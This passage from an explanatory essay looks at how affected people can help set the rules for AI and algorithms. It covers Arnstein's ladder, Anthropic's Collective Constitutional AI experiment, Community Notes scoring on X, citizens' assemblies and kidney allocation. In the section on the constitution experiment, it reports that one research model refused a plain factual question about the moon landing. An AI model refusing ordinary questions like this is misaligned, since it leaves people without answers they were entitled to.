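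For now, the union's most practical option may be to put its study online in a form that AI crawlers can read, since Grossman and colleagues found that Google's overviews less often cited publishers that block its crawler. This would give the union's research to the system it is criticising, and the system could still leave it out.

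## Can affected people help to set the rules?

The hospitality union wants an answer engine to cite its study, and the cook wants her bank to count her years in the trade. Neither can show that a company broke its own rule. An appeal checks whether an output followed a rule, so it can't fix a bad rule. To change the bank's rule, the cook or someone who shares her interests has to take part when the bank sets it.

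The bank's threshold is one thing that borrowers could help to settle. Its break-even point of 0.8 weighs the $1,000 it earns on a repaid loan against the $4,000 it loses on a default, but leaves out what a wrong refusal costs the applicant. Suppose that borrowers get a say and persuade the bank to count that cost too, at $1,000. If p is the probability of repayment, lending is then worthwhile when

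p × (1,000 + 1,000) > (1 − p) × 4,000

or when p is above about 0.67. An applicant at 0.7, whom no appeal could have helped, now gets a loan. But the bank loses an average of $500 on each such loan, since 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 4,000 = −500, and either its shareholders or its other borrowers will have to pay. A bank may therefore be glad to hear borrowers' views and much less willing to follow them.

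### Consultation and power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on involving residents in urban programmes, published a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. The bottom two rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials try to win people over or cure them of their complaints. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because people may hear about a plan, comment on it or get a few seats on a committee, but officials still decide. People have real power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

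The cook's bank would inform people if it published its weights, and consult them if it surveyed its customers. Borrowers would hold power only if their representatives could stop the bank from launching a model.

*Position: The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ladder to AI and argues that communities should have a right to shape the aims, data and acceptable risks of the systems that affect them, which goes further than having an output explained or corrected. It describes four tiers. In the consumer-based tier, people use a product and may fill in a feedback form. In the tier led by private organisations, a company takes some public input but keeps control of the model and its training data. In the government-controlled tier, agencies set binding rules and may consult the public. In the citizen-controlled tier, people hold power directly, for example through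 trusts that manage their data or assemblies that oversee how organisations use AI. Specialists would still settle technical matters in fields such as medicine and aviation.

These tiers sort systems by who is in charge, which is a poor guide to how much say affected people have. A ministry could impose a welfare algorithm without consulting anyone, while a charity could give the people it serves a vote. WeBuildAI, one of the nine projects that Mushkani and colleagues review, came close to the charity example. Donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for distributing donated food. The researchers built a small model of each participant's preferences and used the models to cast votes on where each donation should go. In a test on past donations, the algorithm sent more food to organisations in poorer areas than the staff had, and participants said they trusted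 it more. The project had an advantage over a bank because nobody involved stood to lose money.

### A thousand Americans and a chatbot's rules

Language models make participation easier in one respect, because a developer can train them on rules written in ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model picks which of two answers better fits a written principle, and training then rewards answers of that kind. *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, from the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, explains that this made it possible to train a model on principles the public had written.

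*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations tried this in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who were representative by age, gender, income and region, but it lacked the data to balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends, because many contributions in pilots without this filter were off topic. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

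The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were hateful, duplicated, irrelevant or technically infeasible, leaving 275. Some of these decisions were debatable. One deleted statement proposed barring people with a criminal record from access to AI, which is a bad idea but clearly a rule about AI.

The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose one group has 800 members and the other 200. If 90% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If everyone in the large group agrees but only 60% of the small group does, the score is 0.60, although overall support is higher, at 92% instead of 90%. The measure therefore gives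 a small group considerable power to block statements that a large group supports.

The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.72. They chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they feared that a very different document might disrupt the training. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

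About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on the needs of disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who tried both found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine kinds of social bias tested, especially on disability and physical appearance. It also answered factual questions more often. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. It declined more often when asked for political opinions.

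These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They don't show that the model followed the public's principles, since Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure that. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* also acknowledges that training both models on the same questions was probably a mistake, because some of the questions may have had nothing to do with the principles the public had added.

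Both were small research models, not the Claude that customers use. In March 2024 Anthropic did add one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution, but Anthropic chose which principle to add.

The method also finds rules that people already agree on. Participants proposed both that AI should put the common good above individual rights and that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement won enough support in both groups to enter the constitution. A chatbot still has to answer questions that involve that conflict, and without a public principle the company decides how it answers them. Someone who shares Mouffe's view that conflict between outlooks is permanent would say that the exercise left out the political part.

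### Notes that opponents agree on

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, gives users of the social network X a continuing role. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

The system never asks raters about their politics. It infers who disagrees with whom from their ratings, using a formula that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) sets out:

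predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The positions are numbers on a scale, with opposing camps on either side of zero. If one camp rates a note highly and the other rates it poorly, the last term accounts for the difference, and the note's helpfulness is what remains. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), X publishes a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.4.

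Suppose a post claims most seasonal workers default on their loans. One volunteer writes a note that blames greedy banks for the myth, and another quotes national repayment figures. The same 100 people rate both notes, 80 from one camp and 20 from the other.

| Note | "Helpful" in the camp of 80 | "Helpful" in the camp of 20 | Overall share | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blames the banks | 80 | 4 | 84% | 0.3 |
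| Quotes the figures | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0.5 |

The last column is calculated with the camps at −1 and +1, equally lenient raters and an overall average of 0.3. The note about greedy banks averages 1.0 in one camp and 0.2 in the other. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a position of −0.4 fit both figures, since 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The other note averages 0.8 in both camps, so its position is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. A simple vote would favour the first note, but X would publish only the second. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings, and applies several other checks.

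In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) rebuilt the basic model from 213 million public ratings. X had published 10.85% of the 2.3 million notes with enough ratings to analyse. The share was 27% for notes about scams, which nearly everyone dislikes, but under 7% for notes about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. For notes in Greek it was 7.8%, below average mostly because they attracted about half as many ratings. After they adjusted for that, the Greek rate was 11.7%, and only Hindi, of the ten language groups examined, remained below the global rate.

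They also found that people disagree along more than one dimension. One is roughly left against right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding the second dimension to the model would not by itself get more of the latter published, because their helpfulness scores are low either way. Somebody has to decide whether a note has bridged a divide if Democrats and Republicans both like it but people who distrust health agencies do not, and raters can't vote on that question.

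Raters may also feel pressure to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* notes that marking a note as helpful can count against a rater on X if the system later classifies the note as unhelpful. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an argument by Alimohammadi and colleagues that consensus-based systems push raters in the minority towards the majority's view.

Notes seem to work once X publishes them. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. But many notes come too late or never appear. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that the think tank Demos found notes were largely invisible to users during the riots in Britain in summer 2024. A comment submitted to Meta's Oversight Board (2025) also found notes too slow, and said that such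 criticism had led X to test a new scoring method that November.

X's other response was to let AI write notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X's own team have run programs that propose notes, which people then rate as usual. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes published each day rose by 86% in a year. In June 2026 the company's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones while using 22% of raters' effort. When it and another writer both proposed a note on a post, it was first 60% of the time. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested an independent program that was slower than human writers, although its notes were better than the human average after adjusting for how many people had seen them.

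AI has increased the supply of notes, but its effect on people's influence is harder to judge. Miller and colleagues stress that human raters still decide which notes X shows. Of the posts with a published note, 30% had notes proposed only by humans and 42% had notes proposed only by AI. Miller and colleagues think people saw those AI notes and felt no need to write their own. That may be right, but some volunteers may have stopped trying to compete with a faster writer. The Community Writer discards drafts that raters probably won't agree on, so it will probably add the most coverage where opposing sides already agree, and the least on subjects such as immigration, where the share of published notes is already low.

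Raters on X have more power than people who fill in a survey, since a note can't appear without them. But X has even more power because it controls the rule. It sets the threshold of 0.4, decides how many lines of disagreement to model and can change both. Users control the system's output but have no vote on its design, which is the reverse of what the cook wants from her bank.

### Citizens' assemblies and what came of them

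In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lottery and brief them on a question, and the members discuss it and make recommendations. Technology companies have borrowed the idea. In 2022 Meta brought more than 6,000 people from 32 countries together online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It published the participants' views but had not promised to act on them. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, mention this exercise in a survey of mostly experimental projects, several of which OpenAI funded through a 2023 grant programme.

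OpenAI went somewhat further in August 2025. It asked about 1,000 people in several countries to compare possible answers to contested questions, and looked for places where their preferences conflicted with its Model Spec. It adopted some of the resulting proposed changes to the Spec and rejected others, so the exercise ranks as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

Public bodies have a mixed record too. In 2019 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, helped to run two citizens' juries on whether AI systems should explain their decisions. The jurors cared more about accuracy than explanation in medicine, but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. The two bodies followed the jurors' views in guidance published the next year, which told organisations to fit the explanation to its context. In early 2024, while Belgium held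 the presidency of the EU's Council, it convened a panel of 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI. Negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel met too late to change it.

Taiwan provides the clearest case of adoption. In March 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 people then met online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. They strongly supported making platforms verify who was advertising, and a law passed that July required this. The ministry was already preparing to act against fraud, so the assembly probably shaped and hastened a measure that would have come anyway. Most people also shared the same anger about the issue, whereas an assembly on loan thresholds would have had to choose between the interests of rejected applicants and those of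 the customers who pay for defaults.

### A constitution written by the public

Gilad Abiri thinks that panels run by companies can't solve the problem, however well their organisers choose the members. He wants institutions that a community already accepts to make the rules for AI. His proposal, public constitutional AI, adapts Anthropic's method by changing who writes the constitution. Citizens and other affected groups would deliberate on the principles through a public process, and the resulting constitution would have political authority because a community had made it for itself. Developers would then train their models on it.

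Principles such as "be fair" don't settle particular cases, so Abiri would add AI courts. Suppose the constitution says models should present disputed questions impartially, and the hospitality union complains about a model's answers on seasonal workers. A court would decide whether the question is really disputed and give its reasons. Developers would then use such decisions as training examples. The public rules would become more precise over time, and the union would have somewhere to challenge the framing of an answer.

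*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* objects to Meta's Oversight Board because fair procedures can't give a company the right to make the rules. The same objection applies to Anthropic's experiment. The 1,002 Americans who took part had no mandate from anyone else, and Anthropic was free to ignore them. A legislature is different, because even people who voted against the government usually accept the legislature's right to make law.

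The proposal has several difficulties. A model serves people in nearly every country, so developers would have to train or instruct it differently for each political community, and most small countries could not make a foreign company do so. Abiri answers that jurisdictions should adapt his principles to their own circumstances, and the EU already makes global companies follow European rules. A majority that writes the constitution can exclude a minority. The most serious worry is that a government with power over what chatbots say about politics could use it against its opponents. Independent courts would reduce that danger in countries that have them. Abiri could also reply that a company with the same power may use it against its own opponents, and voters can't remove the company.

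### Who takes part, and on whose terms

People who criticise participation exercises often want more participation. Some researchers use "participation-washing" for exercises that make a system look democratic while the organisers keep control. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a company which runs its own consultation decides who takes part, which questions they discuss and which recommendations are feasible. They cite interviews in which people who work on AI described public involvement as narrow, quick and rarely about what to build.

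Meta did not consult its Oversight Board before it replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with a version of Community Notes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. It later asked the Board only which other countries to leave out of the expansion. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in 2026, the Board advised particular caution in repressive states and during conflicts and some elections. VOX-Pol points out that the Board made no recommendation on whether the expansion was wise.

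Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that participation needs "teeth", meaning legal powers and outside audits. They also want people to be able to refuse a system altogether, an option that organisers rarely offer. A company could provide a weaker but still useful safeguard by promising, before a panel meets, to adopt each recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing by a fixed date. Outsiders could then count how many it adopted, which is currently difficult.

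Johannes Himmelreich has a different objection, that participation is expensive and slow and may lead to worse decisions. He would accept these drawbacks only where power is coercive or affects every part of life, and he denies that this is true of AI itself. Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people can no longer opt out of AI as a whole, since hospitals, banks and courts all use it. Their reply relies on a very broad idea of coercion, because nobody forces the cook to apply to this particular bank. It is much stronger for systems that people can't avoid, such as a welfare agency's software or a credit score that every lender uses. Maas and Moreno Inglés also concede that representatives could take part instead of everyone, which would make participation less expensive.

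Taking part is also work, and organisers often don't pay for it. Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, depends on volunteers, and a small minority of them cast most of the ratings. Mushkani and colleagues report that when African communities helped to build translation tools for their languages, outside companies repackaged and sold some of the results. One solution is to pay people, as courts pay jurors, though this would be riskier on X because it would attract people who rate notes only for the money. Another is to let a community control what it makes, as Māori groups in New Zealand have done by setting conditions for who may use recordings and texts in their language.

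Participation exercises can also leave out affected people. The Anthropic exercise excluded everyone who hadn't been following the news about AI, and the same rule would probably exclude many of the people a welfare algorithm affects. Cohen and Suzor add that nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model affects, because new uses keep appearing. Random selection with quotas is still far more representative than the alternatives, because people who answer public consultations or appeal tend to be organised and confident.

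Even a representative panel can overlook a minority when it adds up its votes. Group-aware consensus protects groups that vote differently on many statements, but it can miss people who differ on only one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 participants are seasonal workers who vote like everyone else except on the statement that AI should favour applicants with steady jobs. If they are split evenly between two groups of 500 and everyone else agrees with the statement, 95% of each group agrees and the score is about 0.90. The statement passes easily, although everyone it would hurt objects. This doesn't always happen. Participants in Anthropic's exercise supported a principle about disabled people that most of them did not need.

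One remedy is to give different groups their own statements instead of looking for a single list that suits everyone. In Generative Social Choice, a project Lazar and Manuali describe, a language model drafts a set of statements to represent a population. Any group that is large enough and agrees on something must get its own statement. With 1,000 people and 20 statements, 50 people are enough, so the seasonal workers would get one. In a test on abortion policy, 84% of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". This works well for describing opinions, or for a chatbot that can present several, but it doesn't help a bank, which needs a single rule on job stability. Lazar and Manuali conclude that language models should help with public discussion but stay out of formal democratic decisions, where people with opposing interests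 need a fair procedure they can see.

### Panels and organised groups

Henry Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han object to the model of a small panel that deliberates until it agrees. They think it treats politics as a reasoning problem for people without interests, when politics is a contest between organised groups. People mostly form their views as members of unions, churches, parties and neighbourhoods. Because these groups last, they can bargain, lose and try again the next year. A panel disbands after its last weekend, and its members cannot make the organiser keep a promise.

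David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how patients helped to shape the American system for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate over a new scoring formula, but then had to share it with patients and donors' families, who had different ideas of fairness. An early proposal would have given more weight to how many years of life a transplant would add, which favoured the young. Older patients and others objected, and the debate lasted about a decade. Under the final rule, adopted in 2013, the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the fifth of patients likely to live longest. For most others, waiting time matters most. The rule counts waiting time from the start of dialysis, which helps patients whose doctors were slow to refer them. Most of those involved found the result acceptable, though nobody got everything they wanted.

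The case shows that affected people can help set the weights of an algorithm that decides who may live. But conditions were unusually favourable, because patients, surgeons and families all knew they had a stake, a public body was in charge, and no company stood to lose profits. Farrell and Han accept that organised groups can be destructive, as some were in Weimar Germany, and that panels can play a supporting role.

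The people with most at stake may have no group to represent them. The cook can join a union, if her town has one, but there is no association of people whom a bank has wrongly rejected. A panel chosen by lottery can include her without waiting for somebody to organise. Panels are therefore useful for finding out what unorganised people think, but organised groups are better placed to make others act on those views. The two could work together if, for example, a union or consumer group pressed a regulator to adopt a panel's recommendations.

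Cohen and Suzor reach a similar conclusion from theories of regulation. They argue that no consultation can settle what the public interest is, because its meaning stays open to dispute and new uses of AI keep raising questions. People therefore need ways to challenge a company's rules after the consultation ends, including those the consultation produced. They call this public contestability and give three conditions for it.

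The public must be able to organise before it can help to set the rules. Groups need money, skills and an official channel for collective complaints, or they spend their effort just getting a hearing. Cohen and Suzor don't want every protest to go through such channels. Activists in San Francisco, for example, disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which an official complaints process would not have allowed.

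Power must also be divided, so that the people who write the rules don't judge complaints about them. Some AI companies have tried to do this internally by placing a non-profit board above the business. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, staff and investors revolted, and he was back within five days. A division of power that depends on a company's staff and investors is weaker than one that a regulator or court enforces.

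The last condition is information from outside the company, such as an independent auditor's figures on how often seasonal workers repay. X's critics already have something similar, because X publishes its scoring code and the ratings behind it. Andreou and Sirivianos used these to show that one line of disagreement was too few. But after June 2026 the public data shrank, and the file behind their main analysis is no longer publicly available.
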